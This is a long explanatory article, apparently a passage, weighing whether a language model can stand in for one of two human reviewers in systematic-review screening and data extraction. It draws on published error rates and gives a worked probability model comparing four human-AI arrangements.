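# Whether AI should replace one of two human reviewers in evidence synthesis

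## Why reviews use two people, and the roles proposed for AI

A systematic review answers a research question by searching for all the relevant studies, selecting those that meet stated criteria, and combining their results by stated methods. It is the main form of evidence synthesis, and many clinical guidelines are based on it. Cochrane, an international not-for-profit organisation that produces systematic reviews, reports that dozens of its reviews formed the evidence base for World Health Organization guidelines on breastfeeding and malaria. By convention, two people judge the studies separately and then compare their answers. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now read and assess an abstract, and researchers have proposed replacing one of the two people with a model.

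### From a clinical question to a guideline

In 2024, researchers in Italy published a systematic review of whether vitamin supplements prevent Covid-19 or help people who already have it. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues, 2025) reused the review's records to test language models and gives the counts for each stage.

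Reviewers first write down which studies will qualify. *Defining the criteria for including studies* (McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues, 2024) notes that doing this in advance is one of the things that separates a systematic review from a narrative one. The vitamin review admitted only randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment.

The next step is to search for studies. Cochrane's *Searching for studies* requires Cochrane reviews to cover several large databases, trial registers and the reference lists of included studies. A typical query combines terms for the disease, the treatment and the type of study. Authors keep the query broad because it will miss any study that doesn't match its terms, but a broad query also returns many irrelevant records. The vitamin search left 7,693 records to read, about one in seven of which had a title but no abstract.

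Reviewers screen records in two passes. They first read titles and abstracts and exclude records that are clearly off topic, then get the full texts of the rest and decide which to include. In the vitamin review, 72 records remained after the first pass and 37 after the second, or about one for every 200 screened. Two authors labelled the records, and a third resolved their disagreements.

The next step is data extraction. For each included trial, someone fills in a form with how many people were in each group, how many fell ill or died, what dose they took, and how long the researchers followed them. These numbers go into the meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many trials into one estimate. A guideline panel works mostly from that estimate and the review's account of how far to trust it. The panel will not reopen the 37 papers, let alone the 7,656 records that the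 reviewers discarded.

### What the second person is for

Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* says that having two people decide reduces mistakes and the chance that one person's biases shape the selection. The mistakes are often slips, such as overlooking the word "randomised" after reading thousands of abstracts. A second reader will probably notice the word, so the two answers differ and the pair looks again. *Collecting data*, the Cochrane handbook's chapter on extraction (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), observes that most disagreements between extractors come from an error by one of them and are easy to settle.

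Some disagreements come from unclear criteria rather than mistakes. For example, if the criteria admit "trials of vitamin supplements" and a record describes vitamin D given together with zinc, one reviewer might keep it and the other drop it. A lone reviewer would have settled the question privately, and perhaps inconsistently from one month to the next. Automation does not remove this kind of judgement. In *Selecting studies and data extraction*, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council acknowledges the tools that partly automate screening but still advises guideline developers to have more than one author make the final selection.

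Bias is harder to catch than error, because a reviewer with a stake in a treatment may read every doubtful trial in its favour without making an obvious error. It therefore matters who the second reviewer is. Li and colleagues prefer extractors from complementary disciplines, such as a methodologist and a topic specialist.

AI could serve some of these purposes better than others. It seems well able to catch slips. But a disagreement reveals a vague criterion only if someone asks why the two answers differ, and a model that returns only a number provides no reasoning to discuss.

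### What Cochrane requires

Cochrane's conduct rules go by the name MECIR (Methodological Expectations of Cochrane Intervention Reviews), and each carries a grade, such as "mandatory" or "highly desirable". The latest version that Cochrane lists dates from August 2023, with no update pending. The rules on duplicate work differ by task:

| Task | At least two people, working independently |
|---|---|
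| Deciding whether a study is eligible | Mandatory |
| Initial screening of titles and abstracts | Desirable, not mandatory |
| Extracting study characteristics | Highly desirable |
| Extracting outcome data | Mandatory |

Under each of the graded standards, review authors must also define in advance how they will resolve disagreements. The rule is stricter for outcome data because these figures feed directly into the synthesis and so affect the conclusions. Li and colleagues add that peer reviewers, editors and users of reviews rarely detect extraction errors, so an error that the second extractor misses will probably go unnoticed.

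Other bodies set different rules. In *Selection of studies*, JBI, an Australian evidence organisation, asks for two or more reviewers at both stages of screening. Under Cochrane's rules, a team that replaces its second title-and-abstract screener with a model departs from a practice classed as desirable. For extracting outcome data, the standard is mandatory and refers to "people". Whether an AI system may count as one of them depends as much on responsibility as on accuracy.

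### How a language model does the work

To screen a record, a program puts its title and abstract into a prompt for the model. Sciurti and colleagues used a prompt with three parts: the topic of the review, the inclusion criteria with a request to rate the record from 0 to 100, and the record itself. It included no examples of correct answers. The program then keeps the record if the rating reaches a threshold, for which they tried 25, 50 and 75. Lowering the threshold keeps more eligible studies but also more ineligible ones.

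Older classifiers learn from labelled examples. Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, describe one that Cochrane uses to identify randomised trials. They trained it on titles and abstracts that volunteers had labelled by hand, and it scores new records by how closely they resemble the labelled trials. Applying such a classifier to a new question means labelling new records, whereas a language model needs only a new description of the criteria.

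The division is not clean, because researchers can also fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on human decisions. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, fine-tuned a small model on 315 abstracts that people had already coded for one review on generative AI in undergraduate computer science teaching.

For extraction, the prompt contains the full text of a report and the list of fields in the form, and the model returns a value for each field. A screening decision has only two possible answers, but a field can have any number of possible answers, and the paper may print several plausible ones for other groups, outcomes or dates. Li and colleagues tell human extractors to record where in the report they found each item and to quote the passage behind any judgement. Requiring the same of a model gives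 a person something to check, but it will not reveal a result that the model missed.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the reference standard

To measure a screener, researchers compare its decisions with a set of decisions that they treat as correct, the reference standard. Yamoah and colleagues ran their fine-tuned model on 8,277 records that it had not seen in training and took the human decisions as the standard. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

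| | Eligible, according to people | Ineligible, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Model keeps the record | 31 | 1,123 |
| Model excludes the record | 3 | 7,120 |
| Total | 34 | 8,243 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of eligible studies that the screener finds, here 31 of 34, or 91%. Specificity is the share of ineligible records that it correctly excludes, here 7,120 of 8,243, or 86%. Each of the 1,123 records wrongly kept takes up some of a person's time, but the three studies wrongly excluded may be missing from the review permanently.

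Sensitivity or specificity alone can mislead. Before fine-tuning, the same model had a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of only 6%, because it kept nearly every record. Overall agreement is an even worse guide. The fine-tuned model agreed with the human decisions on 86% of records, but a program that excluded every record would have agreed on 99.6% and found no eligible studies. Sensitivity is also a coarse measure here because so few studies were eligible, and one more miss would have lowered it by three percentage points.

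A reference standard made of human decisions contains human errors, so a model is marked wrong when it is right and the humans were not. The stage at which those decisions were made also matters. Sciurti and colleagues scored their models once against the human decisions on titles and abstracts and once against the decisions on full texts. In the vitamin review, 35 of the 72 records that passed the earlier stage failed the later one, and a model that excludes those early does no harm. The full-text standard is therefore closer to what a review needs. However, an eligible study that people excluded by its title never reached the full-text stage, so a model that includes it is still marked wrong.

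### Four arrangements

Proposals for using AI in reviews differ in what information the AI is given and who makes the final decision. Triage is used only for screening, but the other three arrangements can also be used for data extraction.

| Arrangement | Who judges what | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | AI judges all records; people judge those it keeps | People can reject what AI kept, but never see what it removed |
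| AI second reviewer | One person and AI each judge every item independently | A human adjudicator can overrule either |
| AI checker | People judge every item, then AI flags decisions that may be wrong | People can revise a flagged decision; AI cannot change it |
| AI sole reviewer | AI judges every item | Nobody, item by item |

Cochrane already offers triage through *Screen4Me*, a service for reviews that use only randomised trials. It combines stored earlier judgements, the trial classifier and a crowd of volunteers, and Cochrane expects the whole service to cut a set of search results by 50 to 70%. Cochrane offers a cut-off for the classifier that is meant to retain 99% of trials, but warns that it will miss "the odd RCT" and advises people to read title-only records themselves. If those misses fell at random, about three in ten reviews with 37 eligible trials would lose at least one.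 No later step is designed to find a missed trial, and having two people screen the remaining records does not help. The published review need not name the missed trial, because Cochrane asks only for the number of records excluded on title and abstract. This is why Sciurti and colleagues hold that triage would need perfect sensitivity to be fully reliable.

With AI as second reviewer, if only one of the two wrongly excludes a study, they disagree and a person looks again. A study is missed without anyone noticing when both exclude it. How often that happens depends on whether they tend to miss the same studies, such as those with badly written abstracts, and can't be worked out from the sensitivity of each alone. Sciurti and colleagues describe two mechanical ways to combine the decisions. The team can keep a record if either reviewer includes it, which they call "in parallel" and favour,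 or only if both do, which loses every study that either one misses. Adjudication lies between these, but it takes labour. If a flawless human had worked beside the fine-tuned model of Yamoah and colleagues, the adjudicator would have had to resolve 1,126 disagreements, and the human would have been right in all of them.

When two reviewers both extract a wrong number, their numbers usually differ, so comparing them reveals the error. This isn't true in screening, where two wrong exclusions always match. In extraction, the pair mainly misses errors when both reviewers misread the paper in the same way, such as by mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation, or when both leave out an outcome.

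The checker resembles the second reviewer, and the AI does the same task in either role if a single person screens first and the AI judges without seeing that person's decisions. The roles differ in who reconsiders a disputed decision. A checker's flag may go back to the person who made the decision, who may be inclined to stand by it, while an adjudicator compares both answers with no earlier decision to defend. An error remains if the AI fails to flag it or the person dismisses the flag. A checker that follows two human reviewers adds a safeguard but saves no work, so it replaces a reviewer only when it follows one.

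With only one reviewer, any error can pass, though some will surface later. If people still read the full texts, they will notice an irrelevant study that a model let through on its abstract, but not a relevant one that it excluded. In this respect, triage by a model is already sole review for the records it removes. In data extraction, a wrong but plausible figure looks the same as a correct one.

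### Verification is not a second judgement

One compromise, in which the model fills in the form and a person checks it, fits none of the four. Each item then has two names beside it, but only the model has answered the question from scratch. Independent reviewers each commit to an answer before seeing the other's, and differences between their answers expose errors. A verifier starts from the model's answer. If the model took the six-month result when the review needed the twelve-month one, the verifier will find that number in the paper and may approve it. If the model omitted an outcome, the form has no entry for the verifier to check.

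Verification is weaker than independent extraction even when both reviewers are human. Li and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which two people extracting independently made fewer errors than one person extracting and another verifying, and Cochrane's mandatory standard for outcome data accordingly requires independent extraction. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contradictory evidence, may widen the gap when AI does the extracting. Independent extraction also leaves two sets of data, which show how often the reviewers disagreed and on which fields, whereas a corrected draft shows only the errors the verifier caught.

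## Measured errors of human reviewers, alone and in pairs

How well an AI reviewer has to perform depends on whom it replaces. As the second reviewer, it replaces one person, so the fair comparison is with a single reviewer. In triage, it removes records that two people would otherwise have read, so it has to match the pair. Researchers have measured the errors of both single reviewers and pairs, much more thoroughly for screening than for data extraction.

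### One screener against two

The usual figures for screening come from *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020), a trial on Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where volunteers sort records for Cochrane. The researchers drew 2,000 abstracts at random from two published reviews, one on a drug topic and one on public health, and used those reviews as the reference standard. The trial's poster, *Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*, lists 491 volunteers, of whom 280 met the entry criteria. These 280 came from 60 countries. After a training exercise, each received 100 abstracts on one of the two topics to mark as relevant or irrelevant. They made 24,942 decisions, about 12 for each abstract.

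| | One reviewer (95% confidence interval) | Two reviewers (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86.6% (80.6 to 91.2) | 97.5% (95.1 to 98.8) |
| Specificity | 79.2% (77.4 to 80.9) | 68.7% (66.4 to 71.0) |

A later analysis of the same decisions, *Risk factors for abstracts falsely excluded during single-reviewer screening* (Affengruber, Emprechtinger and colleagues, 2023), reports 80 eligible studies. At the trial's average rates, one reviewer screening all 2,000 abstracts would miss about 11 of the 80 and send about 400 ineligible records on to the full-text stage. A pair would miss 2 and send on about 600. The second reviewer therefore finds about nine more studies, but adds screening time and about 200 more papers to read.

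The trial randomly assigned volunteers to topics but not to working alone or with a partner, so its comparison of one reviewer with two is not randomised. The pairs seem to exist only in the analysis, which combined decisions that people had made separately. The fall in specificity suggests that an abstract stayed in if either member of a pair chose it, since requiring both votes would have raised specificity and lowered sensitivity. The comparison also leaves out the discussion in which a real pair would settle its disagreements.

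Gartlehner and Affengruber (2020) note in a preliminary report, *The accuracy of single- versus dual-reviewer abstract screening*, that 74% of participants rated their own screening experience as good or very good. But they were working on somebody else's question, with no colleague to ask about a doubtful case. A review team knows its question better, but has to stay attentive through thousands of records rather than a hundred. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

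### Errors inside real reviews

In *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) compared 278,934 individual decisions on titles and abstracts, made by people working on their own reviews, with the final lists of included studies. The decisions came from 25 reviews that one American evidence centre completed between 2010 and 2017. On average, 10.76% of them were wrong. The error rate ranged from about 6% in haematology to 21% in primary care.

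This figure and the trial's 13% measure different things. The trial's figure is the share of eligible studies that a reviewer missed. Wang and colleagues counted every decision that disagreed with the final list, so a reviewer who kept a doubtful abstract made an "error" if the full text later proved ineligible. Most of the errors must have been wrong inclusions like this, which add work but lose no studies. In these reviews one vote was enough to keep a record, so a study on the final list can have had at most one of its two votes against it. The final lists held on average 5.48% of the records, so wrong exclusions made up at most about 2.74% of all decisions, or roughly a quarter of the errors.

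Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool with an error rate similar to a person's may be good enough to act as one reviewer, paired with a human. This amounts to using AI as the second reviewer, but error rate is a poor test of whether a tool can do that job. A program that rejected every record would have an error rate of only 5.48% here, half the human rate. Overall agreement has the same flaw.

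A more recent preprint, *Updated Approach to Error Rates in Systematic Review Screening*, applied the same method to other collections of screening data and found a lower overall error rate, 3.51%. That figure pools human screening with AI-assisted and AI-only screening, and it includes full-text decisions, where the error rate was only 0.15%, so it doesn't show that people have improved. The rate of wrong exclusions was much higher, at 10.89% (confidence interval 4.43% to 17.35%). If that is a share of the eligible records, as its size suggests, it is close to the crowd trial's figure for single reviewers.

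### Why some reviewers and some topics do worse

The share of eligible studies that a single reviewer misses varies widely. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, gathered four earlier evaluations in which nine reviewers, each working alone, screened a total of 23 sets of records. They left out evaluations that used students or beginners. In the median set, the reviewer missed 5% of the eligible studies. The reviewer missed none in five sets and 58% in the worst. Across all 23 sets, reviewers missed 53 of 733 eligible studies, or 7%.

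Experience seems to explain part of the spread. The six experienced reviewers missed a median of 3%, and the three with less experience 13%. This contrast rests on very few people, though. One of the less experienced reviewers did exactly as well as the experienced colleague who screened the same records, while another accounts for 21 of the 53 misses. That reviewer had more than two years of experience and screened for three reviews in agri-food public health. A colleague with more than five years screened the same records:

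| Review | Eligible studies | Missed by the more experienced reviewer | Missed by the less experienced reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 2 | 11 |
| B | 36 | 2 | 7 |
| C (narrowest question) | 18 | 0 | 3 |

Both reviewers did best on review C, which concerned a single population, intervention and pathogen. Waffenschmidt and colleagues suspect that the broader questions in the other two reviews left too much to interpretation. One reviewer's 11 misses remain hard to explain, because both reviewers had practised on 50 records beforehand. The studies this reviewer missed would have substantially changed the findings of all three reviews.

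In the crowd trial, by contrast, Gartlehner and Affengruber detected no statistically significant effect of experience, subject knowledge or being a native speaker on whether a decision was correct. The 2023 analysis by Affengruber and colleagues ranked these among the least important predictors of a wrong exclusion. The findings on experience may be compatible, because the volunteers rated their own experience and had all just completed the same training, which could have narrowed the differences between them. Years of practice may also be a poor guide to how careful a particular person is. *Text mining to support abstract screening* summarises three further studies of human screeners, one of them with 58 students, and *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* reports sensitivities from 47% to 90%. "As good as a human reviewer" is thus a loose standard, and a team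 deciding whether to use AI would do better to compare it with the person it would replace.

The effect of topic is easier to see. In the preliminary report of the crowd trial, single reviewers missed 16% of relevant studies on public health and 9% on the drug topic, for which only randomised trials were eligible. Cochrane Crowd's error rate has varied similarly in other reviews since then. It wrongly rejected only 4 of 109 included studies in *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, but 14 of 123 in *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*. The second paper attributes the errors to a complicated rule about which participants counted and a training module with only five practice records. A language model's prompt may also describe a complicated rule too briefly.

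Some abstracts are difficult for almost all reviewers. Affengruber, Emprechtinger and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics of studies falsely excluded during single-reviewer abstract screening*, examined 924 decisions on 73 eligible studies. Reviewers wrongly excluded a study 18.4% of the time when its abstract gave too little information, compared with 6.0% when it gave enough. Unclear reporting of the study design had a smaller effect, with error rates of 15.4% when the design was unclear and 9.4% when it was clear.

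A second reader helps more on some records than on others. In *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening*, one person could exclude a record alone if it failed several criteria or one of the more objective ones, and sensitivity stayed between 98% and 100%. If AI replaced the second reader only on records like these, good results would be little evidence of how well the AI handles difficult ones.

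### Studies that both reviewers miss

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't count the eligible studies that both reviewers excluded. Most of the evaluations that Waffenschmidt and colleagues collected also leave out such studies, because they used the studies found by double screening as the complete set.

Researchers can estimate how many studies both reviewers missed from the overlap between what each found, much as ecologists estimate a fish population from the number of marked fish in a second catch. *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews* (Edwards et al., 2002) used a method of this kind on 22,571 records, which four reviewers had screened in varying pairs. In one set, the first reviewer found 19 eligible reports and the second found 23, with 18 in common. The second reviewer therefore found 18 of the first one's 19, or 95%. If the second reviewer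 found the same share of all eligible reports, there were 23 × 19 ÷ 18, or about 24.3, in total. Together the two found 24, so by this estimate they missed almost none.

The estimate assumes that a study missed by one reviewer is no harder than average for the other to identify. This assumption fails when an abstract gives no hint that the study is relevant, because both reviewers are likely to miss the study and it then never enters the calculation. The true number of studies missed by both will then be higher than the estimate.

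*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) describes an orthopaedic review with 134 eligible publications. Two screeners wrongly excluded 11 of them (8%) because the titles and abstracts were uninformative. The review team recovered all 11 from the reference lists of included studies. The two screeners missed a larger share than the average pair in the crowd trial, but this is a single case, which Affengruber and colleagues rated at high risk of bias.

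In a review of fibromyalgia treatments, pairs of English-speaking reviewers assessed full texts in other languages and wrongly excluded 6 of 53 eligible studies. The second reviewer had the same language limitation as the first. A language model that reads Turkish or Chinese might be a better partner than another English speaker, though the study did not test one.

### Errors in data extraction

Researchers define data extraction errors differently, so the error rates they report vary. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, searched the literature up to December 2016 and found only six studies. The four that measured how often errors occur reported rates of up to 50%. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* cites earlier work that found errors in 20 of 34 Cochrane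 reviews, and error rates for outcomes as high as 77%. At the lower end, Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, report that around 15% of items are wrong and describe most of the errors as minor, such as rounding mistakes.

Some studies count omissions and incomplete entries as errors, along with wrong values. One study found an error rate of about 30% for people extracting data alone, but it counted "any small discrepancy from the reference standard". By that definition, a misplaced decimal point in the number of deaths and a harmless rounding difference each count as one error. A useful standard for AI has to count major errors separately, meaning those that could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected.

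The evidence on whether experience reduces extraction errors is mixed, as it is for screening. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the protocol for a randomised trial, gives the 30% figure and reports that the rate was the same regardless of the extractor's experience. In the trial team's pilot data, however, less experienced extractors made more errors, especially in numerical results. Mathes and colleagues found two studies that compared extractors with different characteristics, and none on whether training helps.

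Only one of their six studies compared methods of extraction. Buscemi and colleagues (2006) used 30 randomised trials from one review and found that one extractor plus a verifier made about a fifth more errors than two independent extractors. Li, Saldanha and colleagues then ran the randomised trial described in the protocol and published the results in 2019. In that trial, 26 pairs of extractors processed articles by each method in turn. Errors remained in 15% of items after independent extraction, 16% after ordinary verification, and 17% after verification with software that linked each item to its place in the article.

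In the trial, independent extraction had only a small advantage over verification when people did both jobs. This doesn't show how well a person would verify an AI's work, because a model may make different mistakes than a colleague would and present them more plausibly. Even with two people, about one item in seven was wrong, so a model that matched their overall error rate would still make frequent errors.

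### When the reference standard is wrong

All these studies needed a set of correct answers, and most took it from other people's decisions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* combined what three single screeners found, and lists this as a limitation. Tests of AI usually take the correct answers from a pair's decisions. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025), for instance, treated human double-screening decisions in two reviews as the "ground truth" for its models. The protocol *Detecting false exclusions in single reviewer literature screening* (2026) also plans to use two human reviewers as the reference standard for AI tools.

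Such a test not only marks an AI wrong when it corrects both people, but also marks it right when it repeats their mistake.

Suppose that a search retrieves 100 eligible studies, and that a human pair finds 97 of them, roughly as in the crowd trial. Two models each find 90 of the 100:

| | Found among the pair's 97 | Found among the 3 the pair missed | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
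| Model A | 90 | 0 | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Model B | 87 | 3 | 90.0% | 89.7% |

The models are equally sensitive, but A ranks higher on the test because it misses the same studies as people do. B may well be the better choice for a team that wants a second reviewer to catch human mistakes. Its three discoveries would be counted with hundreds of truly wrong inclusions and would barely change its specificity.

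*Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* gives some idea of how often the reference answers are open to dispute. Two people screened 160 abstracts and disagreed on 22, and a third person's decision on those was counted as correct. The AI platform was marked wrong 29 times, 6 of them on the disputed abstracts, where one of the two reviewers had given the same answer as the AI. On the other 23, both reviewers had disagreed with the AI, and their answer was counted as correct.

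The distortion could be larger in extraction, where two reviewers leave more errors. If the human consensus is wrong in 15% of items, a model that extracted every item correctly would appear wrong in 15% of them.

A partial remedy is to have someone recheck every disagreement between the AI and the human standard against the original paper, without knowing which answer was the AI's. This takes much less work than repeating the review, and it credits the AI when it corrects a human error. It would still miss studies that the AI and both people missed, unless they turned up outside the screening, for example in a reference list.

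## What a probability model says about each arrangement

A second reviewer is useful only for the studies that the first one missed. A short formula gives the number of those studies an AI would have to find to match a human. We can use the same reasoning to compare all four arrangements on one hypothetical set of records.

### When two reviewers miss the same study

Suppose that a record stays in the review if either reviewer includes it. The review then loses an eligible study only when both exclude it:

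P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

In the crowd trial of human screeners, one reviewer missed about 13% of eligible studies and a pair missed about 3%. This means the second reviewer missed about 23% (3/13) of the studies the first one missed. If their errors were independent, the second would miss only 13% of those studies, and the pair would miss about 1.7% (13% × 13%) of all eligible studies. Human errors therefore seem to be correlated.

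The rounding matters here, though. With the unrounded miss rates, 13.4% for one human and 2.5% for the pair, the second human also misses 19% of what the first one misses. Independence would give a joint rate of 1.8%. The pair's confidence interval, 1.2% to 4.9%, includes that rate, so the trial alone can't rule out independence.

We should still expect some correlation, because some abstracts are harder than others. Suppose half of the eligible studies are easy and any reviewer misses 3% of them, while the other half are hard and any reviewer misses 23%, for an average of 13%. Two reviewers who never influence each other will both miss 0.09% of the easy studies and 5.3% of the hard ones, or 2.7% overall. That is well above the 1.7% expected if their misses were uncorrelated. Engineers met the same problem when they ran several separately written programs side by side as a safeguard. *Modeling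 software design diversity*, a tutorial on that method, reports that the assumption of independent failures has proved untenable, so someone has to measure the actual dependence, which is hard.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) shows how hard it is to count the studies that two reviewers both miss. A review leader screened 1,131 records on the social meaning of gaze, and four assistants divided the same records among themselves. Of 316 eligible studies, the leader missed 54, the assistants missed 56, and both missed 6. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 10. However, the full-text check covered only records that the leader, the assistants or one of two AI runs had kept. A study that both the leader and the assistants missed was therefore counted only if an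 AI run kept it, so the true number may be higher than 6.

### What an AI partner has to find

On the trial's rounded figures, an AI second reviewer does as well as a human one if it finds about 77% of the eligible studies that the first human missed. If the human misses 13 of 100 eligible studies, the AI has to find 10 of those 13. This target is fairly lenient, since it rises to 81% with the unrounded rates and would be 89% based on the human pair in the gaze review.

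Whether the AI meets the target depends on which studies it misses as well as on its overall sensitivity. An AI with an illustrative sensitivity of 95% misses 5 of the 100 studies. The pair misses none if the human found all 5, but it misses 5 if they are all among the human's 13 misses, which is worse than two people would do. An AI with a sensitivity of only 80% would be a better partner than one whose 5 misses were all shared with the human, provided that no more than 2 of its 20 misses were among the 13. Sensitivity alone is enough to guarantee that the AI meets the target only at 97% or above, because a pair can't miss more studies than its better member does.

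In the gaze review, the assistants and a run of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, had almost the same sensitivity (82.3% and 82.6%), but the leader and the assistants together missed 6 studies, while the leader and the model together missed 9.

Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, suggest that a model working beside a human can trade some sensitivity for fewer wrong inclusions. The formula supports this only if the human finds the additional studies that the model misses. A stricter threshold might instead make the model miss studies that the human also misses, because the studies with the lowest ratings are likely to be those with vague abstracts, which people also tend to exclude.

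An AI that finds different studies hard than people do could share fewer misses with the human reviewer than if their errors were independent. In the illustration with easy and hard studies, suppose the AI again misses 5% overall. If it misses 1% of the easy studies and 9% of the hard ones, it and the human both miss about 1 study in 100. If what is hard for people is easy for the AI, and it misses 9% of the easy studies and 1% of the hard ones, they both miss only a quarter of a study on average. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* describes the same possibility for programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. There, too, the result depends on the covariance, which measures whether the two tend to fail on the same cases.

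Such a gain is most likely for slips, since a model does not get tired after 3,000 abstracts. But one review is too small to show how well a model catches the studies a human misses. If an AI found 10 of a human's 13 misses, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from 46% to 95%. Measuring that rate would also require knowing which 13 studies the human had missed.

### One search, four arrangements

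Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, 100 of them eligible. Each human misses 13 of the 100 and a human pair misses 3, as in the crowd trial. The other numbers are illustrative. The AI has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%, so it keeps 95 eligible studies and 735 of the 4,900 ineligible records. For simplicity, suppose also that people never keep an ineligible record, which overstates their accuracy.

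| Arrangement | Eligible studies missed | Abstracts that people read | Disputed or flagged records to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 3 | 10,000 | 20 |
| One human with AI second reviewer | 0.65 to 5 | 5,000 | about 750 |
| Triage, then two humans | 5 to 8 | 1,660 | about 20 |
| One human with AI checker | 6 | 5,000 | 745 |
| AI sole reviewer | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With AI as the second reviewer, the number of studies lost depends on how many of the human's 13 misses the AI also misses. If their errors are independent, the AI misses 5% of those 13, and the pair loses 0.65 of a study on average. If it misses 23% of them, the pair loses 3, the same as two people. The AI misses only 5 studies in all, so the pair can lose at most 5 (38% of the 13), which is still far fewer than the 13 one person would lose alone.

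Replacing one reviewer with AI saves less than half the labour. People read 5,000 abstracts instead of 10,000, but someone also has to settle the 735 records that the AI wrongly kept, along with a dozen or so disputes over eligible studies. The leader of the gaze review needed 1.04 minutes per record. At that speed, screening would take about 100 hours instead of 174, a saving of 43%, if settling a dispute takes no longer than reading an abstract. By comparison, Affengruber and colleagues cite an estimate that dropping the second screener altogether saves about 60% of screening time.

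Human partners also make wrong inclusions, so only some of the 735 are extra work caused by using AI. At the crowd trial's rates, adding a second person would have sent about 500 more of the 4,900 ineligible records to the full-text stage.

In triage, the AI removes 5 eligible studies and the two humans then miss 3% of the remaining 95, so about 8 are lost in total if the errors are independent. If the AI's 5 include all 3 studies that the humans would have missed, the total is 5, the lowest possible. Correlated errors therefore make triage less harmful, because the AI removes studies that the humans would have missed anyway, although they make a second reviewer less useful. Triage can never lose fewer studies than the human pair would have lost without it, but each person reads only 830 records, a sixth of the original work.

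The AI alone loses 5 studies. Triage followed by two people loses at least as many, because people who screen after triage can only remove records, and they sometimes remove an eligible one by mistake. A team that trusted the AI enough for triage could lose fewer studies by sending all 830 records straight to the full-text stage, but it would have to obtain and read 735 ineligible papers. The comparison with people depends entirely on the AI's assumed sensitivity of 95%. At 87%, the AI alone would do no better than one person.

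Suppose the AI, as checker, flags 10 of the human's 13 wrong exclusions, leaving 3 that nobody will look at again. If the human then dismisses 3 of the 10 correct flags, the review loses 6 studies, compared with 3 if the human had accepted them all, which is the same number as with two human reviewers. Correct flags are easy to dismiss because the AI also flags the 735 ineligible records, so only about one flag in 75 is right. The abstract that misled the reviewer the first time may also mislead them again.

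This adds a second dependence to the model, between a person's first judgement and the same person's response to the machine. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, also concentrated on the correlation between human and machine failures in a similar case, where a person looked for cancer on X-ray films with help from a computer tool.

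### Requiring agreement, and adjudicators who err

All of this assumes that one vote is enough to keep a record (the parallel rule), or that an adjudicator always settles disputes correctly. If both reviewers must include a record (the serial rule), the losses are larger:

P(lost) = P(first misses) + P(second misses) − P(both miss)

Adjudication loses as few eligible studies as the parallel rule if the adjudicator never rejects an eligible study, and as many as the serial rule if the adjudicator rejects every disputed study. The last column below uses an illustrative rate, with the adjudicator rejecting one in five disputed eligible studies.

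| Pair | Lost if either can include | Lost if both must include | Lost if the adjudicator rejects one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI, independent errors | 0.65 | 17.35 | 4.0 |
| Human and AI, AI misses 3 of the human's 13 | 3 | 15 | 5.4 |
| Human and AI, AI misses 5 of the human's 13 | 5 | 13 | 6.6 |
| Two humans | 3 | 23 | 7.0 |

The serial rule is the worst choice in every row. It loses at least as many studies as one human working alone, and with two humans it loses nearly a quarter of them. It does save work. One serial combination of two language models that Sanghera and colleagues tested correctly removed 99% of all records but lost 31% of the eligible ones.

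Errors by the adjudicator can cancel much of the benefit of a second reviewer. *Crowdsourcing citation-screening in a mixed-studies systematic review* reports a screening of 9,546 records, 50 of which were eligible studies. Each of the 50 received at least one volunteer vote of "potentially relevant" or "unsure", so the crowd would have missed none if one such vote had been enough to keep a record. The volunteer who settled disagreements rejected 8 of the eligible studies, which reduced sensitivity to 84%.

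When the same imperfect adjudicator settles disagreements, the human and the AI in the example do slightly better than two humans, because they disagree about fewer eligible studies. But with an AI, the adjudicator must find the 12 disputed eligible studies (in the middle case) among 735 false alarms. If this raised the adjudicator's error rate from one in five to more than one in three, the advantage would disappear. A team can avoid the problem by keeping every record that either reviewer includes, but it must then obtain the full texts of all 735 false alarms.

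### Two language models in place of two people

If a model is cheap to run, a team might use two models and no human screeners. The same formula applies, but the errors of two models seem to overlap more than those of two people.

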